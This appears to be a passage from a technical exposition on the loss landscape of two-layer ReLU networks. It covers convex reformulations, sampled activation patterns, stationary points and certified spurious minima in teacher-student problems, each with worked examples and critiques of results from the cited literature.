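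The second stage restores the constraints by writing each $w_g$ as $p_g-q_g$ with both vectors in the cone $K_g$. If the cone is narrow, $p_g$ and $q_g$ may have to be much longer than $w_g$. For example, to produce a unit vector at right angles to the axis of a two-dimensional cone with half-angle $\varphi$, they need a total length of $1/\sin\varphi$, because their components along the axis must cancel. This total is 2.6 for a cone 45 degrees wide and 11.5 for one 10 degrees wide. No single factor bounds the increase in length for all cones. For cones found by Gaussian sampling in Gaussian data, Kim and Pilanci prove that the factor is at most $2+200c\sqrt{c\log 2n}$ with high probability, which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

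The constants are large. Kim and Pilanci's appendix loses a factor of $\sqrt2$ in the last step, and with this restored the full factor is

$$2\sqrt{40}\,(\sqrt c+1)\bigl(2+200c\sqrt{c\log2n}\bigr).$$

For $n=d=300$ this is about 12,800, and the theorem requires roughly 6,600 patterns at $\delta=0.01$. For $n=300$ and $d=10$ the factor is nearly 7 million, and ten dimensions may not be large enough for the theorem to apply. In their experiment with the second size, Kim and Pilanci report that about 30 neurons in the sampled program are enough to optimise the objective well. The full program is far too large to solve for comparison, so this is encouraging evidence about the sampled programs but doesn't measure their gap to $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. Kim and Pilanci also use the theorem to bound the values that gradient methods reach, which requires a further assumption about how training changes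 the patterns.

### When a multiplicative factor says little

A network with all weights at zero has the objective value $\frac12\|y\|^2$. If the optimum is at least $\frac{1}{2F}\|y\|^2$, this network already meets any theorem's guarantee of a value within a factor $F$ of the optimum. In the two-point example, the zero network is within a factor of 2 of the optimum whenever $\beta\ge0.29$.

To see where this happens for Kim and Pilanci's theorem, take $n=d=300$ and labels of $\pm1$, so that the zero network has objective 150. The largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ is typically about 1,200, and the lower bound from the first stage of the proof then puts the optimum comfortably above $\beta/4$. Multiplying by 12,800 gives at least $3{,}200\,\beta$, which exceeds 150 once $\beta$ is above about 0.05. For larger $\beta$, the theorem guarantees nothing better than setting every weight to zero.

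The guarantee is informative for weaker penalties. If some network fits the labels exactly, $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ tends to zero as $\beta$ does. The theorem then implies that $\tilde P$ also tends to zero, so the sampled patterns must be able to fit the labels. Dividing both values by $\beta$ gives the total outer weight required for an exact fit in each program, and the theorem limits how much larger this weight can be in the sampled program. The theorem does not show that the two fitted networks make similar predictions on new inputs.

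### Patterns from low-rank data

Ergen and Pilanci reduce the number of patterns in another way, which does not require random inputs. They replace $X$ by its best rank-$k$ approximation $\hat X_k$, list the patterns of $\hat X_k$, and solve the convex program with those patterns while keeping the original $X$ in the loss. For 300 inputs in ten dimensions, $k=5$ lowers the maximum number of patterns from about $10^{17}$ to $6.6\times10^8$, and $k=3$ to about 90,000.

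Let $P_{(k)}$ be the training objective of the resulting network. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the vector of outputs, and the activation by at most $R$ per unit change in its input, then

$$P_{\mathrm{cvx}}\ \le\ P_{(k)}\ \le\ P_{\mathrm{cvx}}\Bigl(1+\frac{LR\,\sigma_{k+1}}{\beta}\Bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value of $X$ that the approximation discards. For ReLU, $R=1$. The squared loss has no finite $L$, because its slope grows with the error. The unsquared distance $\|f(X)-y\|$ has $L=1$.

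The bound is useful only if the discarded singular values are small compared with $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma_{k+1}=0.01$, the factor is $1.1^2=1.21$. Ergen and Pilanci's numerical test uses $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma_{k+1}=1$, which gives a factor of $11^2=121$, although the values they computed were much closer to the optimum than that. They expect the factor to be close to 1 in practice because the singular values of real data decay quickly. Fast decay alone does not ensure this, because the singular values also tend to grow with the number of examples. Repeating every example four times, for instance, doubles all the singular values of $X$. With a fixed $\beta$, a larger data set therefore generally needs a higher $k$ for the same guarantee.

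## Why a stationary point need not be a global optimum

Most people train networks by running gradient descent on the weights rather than solving a convex program. Each step takes little compute, but progress stops wherever the gradient vanishes. Wang and colleagues cite results that the limit points of stochastic gradient descent on such objectives are almost surely stationary in the Clarke sense. For two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, the convex program determines the objective's value at each of these points. Losses are again sums over the examples.

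### Kinds of stationary point

In a ReLU network, the kinks in the objective come from inputs that lie exactly on a neuron's boundary, where $x_i\cdot w=0$. For such an input, Clarke's definition allows any slope $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1 for the ReLU, and the weights are stationary only if some choice of these slopes makes all the derivatives zero.

Stationary points differ in what surrounds them:

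- At a strict saddle, some direction has negative curvature, so the objective falls in proportion to the squared distance. Ma's example $x_1^2+x_2^3$ has a saddle at the origin that is not strict.
- At a strict local minimum, every other nearby point has a higher value.
- At a flat local minimum, no nearby point is lower, but some points arbitrarily close by have the same value.

Without weight decay, every minimum with a non-zero neuron is flat in at least one direction, because rescaling the neuron's weights doesn't change the loss. Weight decay fixes the scale, so strict minima become possible.

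Whether training can escape from a point depends partly on the paths leading away from it. Wang and colleagues define the valley of a point as the set of all points reachable from it by a continuous path along which the objective never increases. The valley is spurious if it contains no global minimum.

A one-neuron network has a spurious valley if we change the labels in the two-point example to 1 at $x=1$ and 2 at $x=-1$. With $\beta=0.5$, the best neuron with $w>0$ has objective 2.375, and the best with $w<0$ has 1.375. Any path between them must cross $w=0$, where the network outputs zero and the objective is at least 2.5. The best neuron with $w>0$ is therefore a strict local minimum in a spurious valley.

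### Two neurons on the same side

In the original example, the inputs are $1$ and $-1$ and both labels equal 1. Two neurons is the critical width for this example, so a network with two neurons can reach $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$, which is 0.75 at $\beta=0.5$.

Suppose both inner weights are positive. Neither neuron is active at $x=-1$, so a small change in any weight leaves the output there at zero. The error at $x=-1$ is at its largest, but it contributes nothing to the gradient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

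$$\bigl(1-f(1)\bigr)a_j=\beta w_j,\qquad \bigl(1-f(1)\bigr)w_j=\beta a_j .$$

For non-zero neurons, the solution is $a_j=w_j$ and $f(1)=w_1^2+w_2^2=1-\beta$. The outputs and the penalty are the same as for the best single neuron, so the objective is $P_1$, which is 0.875 at $\beta=0.5$. If all four weights start positive and $f(1)$ starts below 1, gradient descent with small enough steps keeps the weights positive and converges to a solution of this form.

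The point is a local minimum, because nearby weights also have $w_1,w_2>0$ and no such network has an objective below $P_1$. It is flat, since every pair with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1-\beta$ does equally well. These pairs form an arc, and sliding along it leads out of the trap. Start from two neurons at $(w,a)=(0.5,0.5)$. Let the first grow to $(\sqrt{0.5},\sqrt{0.5})$ while the second shrinks to $(0,0)$, keeping $w_1^2+w_2^2=0.5$. The objective stays at 0.875 throughout. Then turn the freed neuron towards the other input by setting it to $(-s,s)$, which gives

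$$0.875-\frac{s^2}{2}+\frac{s^4}{2}.$$

This falls steadily to 0.75 as $s^2$ rises from 0 to 0.5. The local minimum is spurious, but its valley also contains a global minimum. Gradient descent does not find the path by itself, because the gradient is zero along the whole arc.

The stationary points of the two-neuron network, at $\beta=0.5$, are:

| Neurons | Objective | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 1 | Strict saddle |
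| One zero, one active on either input | 0.875 | Strict saddle |
| Both non-zero, active on the same input | 0.875 | Flat local minimum |
| One active on each input | 0.75 | Strict local minimum, global |

The second and third rows describe the same function on the data, at the same penalty, and differ only in whether a neuron is free to change direction. Wang and colleagues prove that if merging parallel neurons gives a local minimum, the network before merging was also a local minimum. The converse is false, because merging in this example turns a local minimum into a saddle.

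Extra width does not remove these points. Any number of neurons can share the weight $1-\beta$ at $x=1$, and the result is still a local minimum at 0.875. In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) cite Haeffele and Vidal for the claim that all local minima are global once $m\ge n+1$. The two-point example with three neurons on the same side is a counterexample. At that width, every point does have a non-increasing path to a global minimum. This rules out spurious strict minima, because any path leaving a strict minimum must rise, but it allows flat ones. Wang and colleagues make the same mistake in their summary when they say that wide networks have no spurious local minima. They later state correctly that all strict local minima are global.

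Width makes bad stationary points rarer. With two inputs and $m$ neurons, there are $2^m$ ways to assign an input to each neuron, and only two of them assign every neuron the same input. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) studies this kind of proportion for general data by counting the regions of constant activation pattern that contain a global minimum.

Teacher–student problems can have spurious minima even with unlimited data. However, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that one two-neuron case has no spurious minima where both student neurons are non-zero.

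### Every stationary point solves a sampled convex program

In the example, a network stuck at 0.875 is at the best solution possible with neurons that are active only at $x=1$. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for every stationary point, for any data and any width.

The theorem uses a finer record than the activation pattern. Each neuron has a three-way pattern, which records whether $x_i\cdot w$ is positive, negative, or exactly zero on each input. A convex program built from all three-way patterns has the same optimal value as the usual one, $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$. The sampled version of this program keeps only the three-way patterns of the neurons in a given network, and requires $x_i\cdot p=0$ on the inputs that a pattern marks as zero. According to the theorem, if the network is Clarke stationary, merging the neurons that share a pattern gives a global optimum of the sampled program.

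Wang and colleagues check the optimality conditions of the sampled program directly. For the squared loss, the first dual gives a short version of the argument. Let $z$ be the network's outputs, $v=y-z$ its residuals, and $(w,a)$ a non-zero neuron. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, with 1 for active inputs, 0 for inactive ones and some $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1 on the boundary. Stationarity requires

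$$\beta a=v\cdot(Xw)_+,\qquad \beta w=a\,X^{\top}Dv .$$

Take the inner product of the second equation with $w$. Boundary inputs drop out because $x_i\cdot w=0$, which leaves $\beta\|w\|^2=a\,v\cdot(Xw)_+=\beta a^2$. So $\|w\|=|a|$, the scale at which the penalty is smallest. For any other vector $u$ with the same three-way pattern,

$$|v\cdot(Xu)_+|=|u\cdot X^{\top}Dv|=\beta\,\frac{|u\cdot w|}{\|w\|}\le\beta\|u\| .$$

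This is the dual constraint, restricted to one pattern. The residuals $v$ of a stationary network therefore satisfy every constraint of the sampled program's dual, and the dual objective at $v$ is $v\cdot y-\frac12\|v\|^2$. The first stationarity equation also implies that the total penalty is $v\cdot z$, so the network's objective is $\frac12\|v\|^2+v\cdot z$. Since $y=v+z$, this equals the dual objective at $v$, so no solution of the sampled program has a lower objective than the network.

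Two neurons with the same three-way pattern and the same sign of outer weight must attain equality in the bound above, so they are parallel. This is why neurons at a stationary point can always merge without changing the loss.

For a network with at least $m^*$ neurons, the optimisation gap at a stationary point is now easy to describe:

$$\text{optimisation gap}=\tilde P-P_{\mathrm{cvx}},$$

where $\tilde P$ is the value of the sampled program. The gap is exactly the value lost by the missing patterns. In the two-point example, the stuck network has only the pattern that is active at $x=1$, so the value of its sampled program is $P_1$, or 0.875 at $\beta=0.5$. Restoring the pattern that is active at $x=-1$ lowers it to 0.75, and the difference of 0.125 is the optimisation gap. If both neurons are zero, the program has no useful patterns and its value is 1, as in the table. For a network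 narrower than $m^*$, $\tilde P-P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ also includes the relaxation gap.

The algebra also shows that the objective at any stationary point equals $\frac12\|y\|^2-\frac12\|z\|^2$, so among stationary points on the same data, those with a larger output norm $\|z\|$ have a lower objective. The stuck network has outputs $(0.5,0)$ and objective $1-0.125=0.875$, while the optimal one has outputs $(0.5,0.5)$ and objective $1-0.25=0.75$.

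There are finitely many sets of patterns, so the objective takes only finitely many values at stationary points, however many weights the network has. Kim and colleagues prove that the inner weight vectors at stationary points also have only finitely many possible directions, and that the duals of the sampled programs determine these directions.

The theorem does not specify which patterns training will keep. Ergen and Pilanci compare gradient descent to an active-set solver, which works with a few variables of the convex program at a time. In this analogy, patterns enter and leave the active set as the neurons move, so the final patterns depend on the whole training run.

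### Inputs exactly on the boundary

The three-way patterns cannot be replaced by ordinary ones, which count each boundary input as either active or inactive. Ergen and Pilanci state the theorem with one ordinary pattern per neuron and extend it to activations that multiply negative inputs by a constant $\kappa<\frac12$. The extension works with three-way patterns.

A single neuron is enough to see why. Take inputs $x_1=(1,-1)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, both labels 1, $\beta=0.5$, and the neuron $w=(\sqrt{0.5},0)$, $a=\sqrt{0.5}$. Its outputs are $(0.5,0)$ and its residuals $(0.5,1)$, and $x_2$ lies on its boundary. The stationarity condition is

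$$(0.5,\ \delta-0.5)=(0.5,\ 0),$$

which holds for $\delta=0.5$, so the point is Clarke stationary. Its objective is 0.875. But it sits on a ridge. If the second coordinate of $w$ rises, the neuron becomes active at $x_2$ and the error there falls. If it drops, the output at $x_1$ rises towards its label. Both moves lower the objective, and Clarke's definition accepts the point only because it averages the slopes on the two sides.

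The three-way program allows no movement off the boundary, and its optimum is 0.875, as the theorem requires. With ordinary patterns, the optimum is about 0.795 if we count $x_2$ as active and 0.791 if we count it as inactive, both below 0.875, so the neuron solves neither program. Ergen and Pilanci argue that the maximum correlation with the residuals cannot lie strictly inside both neighbouring cones. They interpolate between the two maximisers as if the correlation were a single linear function, but the correlation has a different slope in each cone. In this example, the largest correlation is 0.71 on either side of the boundary, compared with $\beta=0.5$ on it.

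Random perturbations would push training off this ridge, but training can get stuck at other boundary points. If we change the first input to $(1,1)$ and the second label to $-1$, the same neuron is again stationary, but the objective now rises on both sides. Moving into the active region makes the output at $x_2$ positive when it should be negative, and moving the other way lowers the output at $x_1$. The neuron is a strict local minimum of the one-neuron problem, with $x_2$ exactly on the boundary. In this case an ordinary pattern with $x_2$ inactive does give the right value. If no input lies on the boundary of any non-zero neuron, the ordinary and three-way versions of the theorem agree.

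The converse of the theorem is false for both kinds of pattern. With inputs $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ and both labels 1, the same neuron solves the three-way program for its pattern. However, it is not stationary, because turning it towards $x_2$ improves the fit at both inputs. Solving sampled programs can therefore produce points where gradient descent would not stop.

### Bounding the gap of a trained network

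The theorem gives the gap as a difference of two optimal values, but computing $P_{\mathrm{cvx}}$ may be infeasible. Pilanci and Ergen note that the dual is enough to give an upper bound on the gap, whether or not the network is stationary. To compute the bound, we take any vector $v$ that satisfies the dual constraint and subtract its dual value, $v\cdot y-\frac12\|v\|^2$, from the trained network's objective.

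The residuals are a natural place to look for such a vector. Let $M$ be the largest correlation that any neuron with $\|u\|\le1$ could have with them. If $M\le\beta$, the residuals satisfy the constraint as they are. Otherwise, multiplying them by $s=\beta/M$ makes them satisfy it. For a stationary network with squared loss, the resulting bound simplifies to

$$\text{optimisation gap}\ \le\ (1-s)\,R+\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}\|v\|^2,$$

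where $R$ is the network's weight-decay penalty. If the best possible new neuron has a correlation only 1% above $\beta$, the gap is at most about 1% of the penalty plus a tiny fraction of the squared error.

The stuck network in the two-point example has residuals $(0.5,1)$ and penalty 0.25. A neuron with $u=-1$ has correlation 1 with these residuals, so $M=1$ and $s=0.5$. The bound is $0.125+0.156=0.281$, more than twice the true gap of 0.125. A better dual vector, $(0.5,0.5)$, satisfies the constraint and has value 0.75, which gives the gap exactly.

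Finding $M$ exactly requires the NP-hard search for the best neuron, but an overestimate of $M$ still gives a valid lower bound, since it only shrinks the residuals more than necessary. One overestimate that is easy to compute is $\|v\|$ times the largest singular value of $X$. In the example it is about 1.58, which weakens the bound on the gap to 0.46. An underestimate, such as the value attained by the best neuron found in a local search, may not give a valid lower bound, because the scaled residuals may violate the constraint and the resulting value may lie above the optimum.

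### A test of global optimality

To decide whether a network is exactly optimal, Wang and colleagues first merge its neurons until there is at most one for each combination of pattern and sign. They then translate the network into a point of the convex program and check the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are necessary and sufficient for optimality here because the problem is convex.

For a pattern $g$ with $p_g=0$, the test checks whether some multipliers $\alpha_g\ge0$ satisfy the pattern's dual constraint, $\|X^{\top}D_gv+X^{\top}(2D_g-I)\alpha_g\|\le\beta$. If $p_g\ne0$, the vector inside the norm must equal $\beta p_g/\|p_g\|$, and a multiplier can be positive only for an input orthogonal to $p_g$. The test repeats this with $-v$ for the neurons with negative outer weights. Each check is a small convex problem, and the network is globally optimal if every check succeeds.

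The stuck network passes the test for the pattern that is active at $x=1$. For the pattern that is active at $x=-1$, the norm is $1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2$, which is at least 1 for any non-negative multipliers and so always exceeds $\beta=0.5$. The network therefore fails the test for this pattern, and the neuron it lacks is one with this pattern.

Such a failure leads directly to a better network if one neuron is zero. Let $u$ be a unit vector with correlation $M>\beta$, and set the idle neuron to $(su,\pm s)$, with the sign that reduces the error. The objective changes by

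$$-(M-\beta)s^2+\frac{s^4}{2}\|(Xu)_+\|^2,$$

which is negative for small $s$. A stationary network with a zero neuron is therefore either globally optimal or at a strict saddle. The flat local minimum at 0.875 escapes this conclusion because both of its neurons are in use.

Wang and colleagues describe the test as polynomial in the number of examples and neurons, which is correct when the input dimension is fixed. But the test has to check every activation pattern, including those the network does not use. A fast test for unrestricted dimension is unlikely to exist, since even the all-zero network is hard to check.

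The test also compares the network with networks of every width, so below the critical width even the best network fails it.

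## Local minima that remain with unlimited data

The stuck network in the two-point example could not improve because neither of its neurons was active at $x=-1$. If the inputs instead point in every direction with equal probability, every non-zero neuron is active on half of the distribution, so this trap disappears. But some bad minima provably remain even with unlimited data of this kind, and even when the labels come from a network that the trained one could copy exactly.

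### Gaussian inputs and a closed form

In a teacher–student problem, a fixed network called the teacher produces the labels, and training adjusts a second network, the student, to match them. Let the teacher have $k$ neurons $v_1,\dots,v_k$ and the student $m$ neurons $w_1,\dots,w_m$, all with outer weight 1. Fixing the outer weights loses nothing as long as they are positive, because the length of each $w_i$ can carry the scale. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the objective is the population risk without a penalty:

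$$F(w_1,\dots,w_m)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m (w_i\cdot x)_+-\sum_{j=1}^k (v_j\cdot x)_+\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

If $m\ge k$, the student can copy the teacher's neurons and set any spare ones to zero, so the global minimum of $F$ is zero. The value of $F$ at any point is therefore both the optimisation gap and the excess population risk at that point.

Expanding the square leaves averages of products of two neurons. Such a product depends only on the part of $x$ in the plane of the two weight vectors. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, both neurons are active on an arc of angle $\pi-\varphi$, and integrating over that arc gives

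$$h(w,v)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot x)_+(v\cdot x)_+\bigr]=\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\bigl(\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\bigr).$$

The population risk is therefore an explicit function of lengths and angles:

$$F=\frac12\sum_{i,j}h(w_i,w_j)-\sum_{i,j}h(w_i,v_j)+\frac12\sum_{i,j}h(v_i,v_j).$$

A useful baseline is the loss of the best constant prediction, which is half the variance of the labels. For a teacher with $k$ orthogonal neurons of length 1, this is about $0.17k$, or 1.02 for six neurons and 3.41 for twenty.

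### A certified minimum with six neurons

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proves that $F$ has spurious local minima when the teacher's neurons are orthogonal with length 1 and both networks have between 6 and 20 neurons. It also proves this for some students with one more neuron than the teacher, starting with an eight-neuron teacher and a nine-neuron student.

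Their proof begins with gradient descent, which finds a point where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is not. Since the gradient is never exactly zero in practice, they then have to show that a true local minimum lies close by. Suppose that the gradient at the point $w$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, that every direction has curvature at least $\lambda>0$, and that $B$ bounds the third derivatives nearby. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at distance $t$ from $w$ is at least

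$$F(w)+t\Bigl(\frac{\lambda t}{2}-\frac{Bt^2}{6}-\varepsilon\Bigr).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the bracket is positive at some small radius $r$, so the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius $r$ than at its centre. The point in the closed ball where the loss is lowest must then lie inside the sphere, so it is a local minimum. A bound on how fast $F$ can change shows that the loss at this minimum is still above zero. Safran and Shamir checked these inequalities with software that guarantees its numerical accuracy, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

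For six neurons, the certified minimum lies within $1.12\times10^{-7}$ of the following point, where the teacher's neurons are the six coordinate directions:

| Student neuron | Weight on its own teacher direction | Weights on the other teacher directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.60$ | $0.22$ on each |
| 2 to 6 | $0.99$ | $0.31$ on direction 1, $-0.05$ on each of the rest |

Five student neurons nearly match their teacher neurons, and the remaining one points away from its teacher neuron. The loss is 0.025, about 2.5% of the loss of the best constant predictor, so the student has learned most of the function.

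The result also holds when the teacher is only nearly orthogonal, because a small enough change to the teacher leaves the loss everywhere on the sphere above the loss at its centre. Random vectors in a space of high dimension $d$ are nearly orthogonal, so Safran and Shamir conclude that a teacher with random Gaussian weights also produces spurious minima, except with a probability that falls exponentially in $d$.

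### How often gradient descent ends in one

A minimum has little effect on training if almost no run reaches it. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20, and used their certificate to verify nearly all of the suspicious end points. For some of the teachers, the table gives the share of runs that ended near a certified spurious minimum.

| Teacher width | Student of equal width | Student with one more neuron |
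|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

When the student and teacher each had twenty neurons, 94% of runs ended in a spurious minimum, but the average loss at these minima was only 0.033, about 1% of the loss of the best constant predictor. Runs with fewer than six neurons always seemed to reach the global minimum. No run ended in a spurious minimum when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, and Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently wide student might have no spurious minima.

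### Splitting a neuron

Adding neurons can make it possible to escape a spurious minimum. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, take a minimum of the narrower student and replace one neuron $w$ with two parallel neurons, $\alpha w$ and $(1-\alpha)w$. The wider student computes the same function and is still at a stationary point, but this point may now be a saddle.

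To see why, we can tilt the two parts in opposite directions by adding a small vector $\delta u$ to one and subtracting it from the other, with $u$ perpendicular to $w$. The combined output stays the same on inputs where both parts are active or neither is. It rises in a thin wedge of inputs near the boundary $w\cdot x=0$, where only one part is active. If the student's output near this boundary was too low on average, with each input weighted by $(u\cdot x)^2$, the tilt reduces the loss. If this weighted average was too high for every choice of $u$, no such tilt can help.

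Safran and colleagues express this condition through a block of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. They prove that if a student is no wider than the teacher, and the lengths of its neurons at a spurious minimum add up to at most $k$, then at least one of those neurons can be split to produce a saddle. They could not prove that every minimum satisfies this limit on the lengths. In their experiments, with 600 runs at each width from 6 to 100, every minimum they found did satisfy it, and splitting any neuron gave a saddle.

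By contrast, adding neurons makes the loss less regular around the global minima. When the student and teacher have equal widths, there are $k!$ separate global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons, and the loss is strongly convex around each. With a single extra neuron, the global minima form continuous sets, because one teacher neuron can be split between two student neurons in any proportion. Safran and colleagues prove that the loss then has negative curvature arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no neuron is zero. The benefit of extra neurons in this problem therefore cannot come from making the loss more convex near the global minima.

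Splitting also explains only the minima that a wider student inherits from narrower ones. A wider student can have new minima, such as the certified minimum for the eight-neuron teacher and nine-neuron student. Seven student neurons nearly match their teacher neurons, and the other two both have negative weights on the remaining teacher direction. These two are about 40 degrees apart, so they are not parts of a single split neuron.

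Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, predict where these cases begin by following families of symmetric minima as the teacher's width grows, using power series in the width. One family has the symmetry of the six-neuron minimum, with one exceptional neuron and the rest interchangeable. When the student and teacher have equal widths, its members are minima from six teacher neurons onwards. With one extra student neuron, they are minima only from eight onwards, and with two, the whole family becomes saddles. Six and eight are also the smallest teacher widths at which Safran and Shamir found minima with zero and one extra neuron, respectively. In a more symmetric family, where all the neurons are interchangeable, one extra neuron is enough to turn the minima into saddles.

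### Families of minima with reversed neurons

The loss depends on the weights only through lengths and angles, so it is possible to follow training without tracking the weights themselves. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, use three tables of inner products, called overlaps, where $d$ is the input dimension:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{d},\qquad R_{ij}=\frac{w_i\cdot v_j}{d},\qquad T_{ij}=\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{d}.$$

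The factor $1/d$ comes from the scaling of the weights. $Q$ describes how the student's neurons relate to one another, $R$ describes how they relate to the teacher's, and $T$ is fixed. The rates of change of $Q$ and $R$ under gradient descent with very small steps depend only on these three tables. When the student and teacher have 17 neurons each, there are 442 numbers to track, whatever the input dimension. Stochastic gradient descent that draws a fresh example at every step follows the same equations when $d$ is large and the learning rate is small enough. These minima can therefore also trap a method that never reuses an example.

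Runs from random starts ended at a few distinct loss levels. Huang and colleagues found that each level corresponds to a number $k_1$ of student neurons that are anti-aligned, meaning that they have a negative overlap with their teacher neurons. The six-neuron minimum above has $k_1=1$. To calculate the levels, they assumed that neurons within each group, aligned or anti-aligned, have the same overlaps. For networks of equal width, this reduces the conditions for a stationary point to 11 equations, which they solved numerically. The predicted losses match the levels in the simulations, but this agreement does not prove that each family consists of minima.

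The aligned neurons turn slightly to offset the large error that a single anti-aligned neuron would cause if they still copied the teacher exactly. In the six-neuron example, this turn produces the weights of 0.31 on direction 1. Once the aligned neurons have turned, the gradient on the anti-aligned neuron vanishes, so gradient descent does not move it back towards its teacher neuron. More anti-aligned neurons require more compensation, and with enough of them the arrangement becomes unstable.

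Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts for a 17-neuron teacher and three student widths. Their breakdown by family is:

| Anti-aligned neurons | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

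One extra neuron removes the family with a single anti-aligned neuron, but the share of runs ending with four anti-aligned neurons rises slightly. About 19% of the runs at width 18 fall outside these rows. Huang and colleagues also show minima with five and six anti-aligned neurons at that width, and separately report that about 6% of runs had not settled. At width 19, roughly 36 of the 10,000 runs still ended in a spurious family, so two extra neurons do not remove every minimum that training can reach. Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs could have missed an outcome this rare.

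The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. In a comparison of training methods with the same three student widths, Huang and colleagues report that gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% of runs. They do not explain why the last figure, for width 19, is so far below the 99.63% in the breakdown by family. They describe their study as being in close agreement with Safran and Shamir's, but in a further set of runs at width 18 they count 36.88% spurious minima, compared with Safran and Shamir's 20.9%. The first extra neuron raises the success rate from about 13% to around 60% in each of Huang and colleagues' counts, and from about 10% to more than 75% in Safran and Shamir's runs.

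Huang and colleagues also conclude that one extra neuron eliminates simple defects with a single anti-aligned neuron, which is true only if the anti-aligned neurons being counted are student neurons. In the certified minimum with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons, two student neurons are anti-aligned with the same teacher neuron, so a defect that reverses a single teacher direction can still exist with one extra student neuron.

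### A minimum that persists at every width

For some non-orthogonal teachers, spurious minima remain no matter how many extra neurons the student has. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. Their teacher has two-dimensional inputs and three neurons of length 1, which point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Every student with three or more neurons has a spurious local minimum for this teacher.

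They begin with a student of width three. They show that the loss is strongly convex throughout a tiny box around a candidate point, without bounding third derivatives, and that the gradient at the box's centre is almost zero, so the box contains exactly one local minimum. The loss there cannot be zero, because the teacher's output has a kink along a line where the student's is smooth. The proof checker Lean verified the calculation. Calculated from the coordinates they give, the loss is about 0.0042, or 1.7% of the loss of the best constant prediction.

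The test for splitting a neuron explains why width does not help. In two dimensions, a neuron's boundary is a line through the origin and only one pair of opposite tilts is possible, so we only need to compare the student's output with the teacher's on that line. The table gives the sum of each network's outputs at the two points on the line at distance 1 from the origin.

| Student neuron | Length | Angle | Student's output | Teacher's output | After splitting |
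|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 319.9° | 1.651 | 1.803 | Saddle |
| 2 | 1.391 | 190.1° | 1.265 | 1.585 | Saddle |
| 3 | 0.604 | 65.4° | 2.107 | 1.998 | Local minimum |

Splitting neuron 1 or neuron 2 makes it possible to lower the loss, because tilting the two parts raises the student's output on the neuron's boundary, where it is too low. On the boundary of neuron 3, the output is already too high, and tilting would raise it further. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the point remains a local minimum when neuron 3 is split into any number of parallel parts. For width $m$, they split it into $m-2$ equal parts. The minimum is strict at width three and flat at greater widths, since length can move between the parts without changing the loss.

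Neuron 3 points almost directly away from the teacher neuron at 240 degrees, so this minimum also involves a reversed neuron. Its existence rules out a general theorem that sufficiently wide students have no spurious minima in this setting, so theorems about width need other assumptions, such as a finite sample or particular starting weights. It is consistent with the theorem of Safran and colleagues, which assumes an orthogonal teacher and guarantees only that splitting some neuron gives a saddle.

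Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, with two-dimensional inputs and positive outer weights, a stationary point has at most $2k$ distinct neuron directions, however many neurons the student has.

### Removing the minima with a linear skip connection

A small change to the architecture removes this minimum. A linear skip connection adds a term $b\cdot x$ to the network's output, with a vector $b$ that training adjusts along with the other weights. Its effect follows from splitting the ReLU into an even and an odd part:

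$$(z)_+=\frac{|z|}{2}+\frac z2 .$$

The part $|z|/2$ is the same for $w$ and $-w$, so a reversed neuron still gets it right. If a student copies every teacher neuron except that it has $-v$ in place of $v$, its error is

$$(-v\cdot x)_+-(v\cdot x)_+=-v\cdot x ,$$

which is purely linear. A skip connection with $b=v$ corrects it completely. Without one, the only way to supply the missing linear term is to turn the other neurons towards $v$, which spoils their even parts. This is the compensation that Huang and colleagues describe. Their simulations with the error function, a smooth activation that is odd and so has no even part, produced no anti-aligned neurons, as we would expect from this explanation.

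Under the Gaussian distribution, even and odd functions are uncorrelated, so the loss separates into two terms. Let $F_C$ be the loss when both networks use $|z|/2$ instead of the ReLU. Then

$$F=F_C+\frac18\Bigl\|\sum_i w_i-\sum_j v_j\Bigr\|^2 .$$

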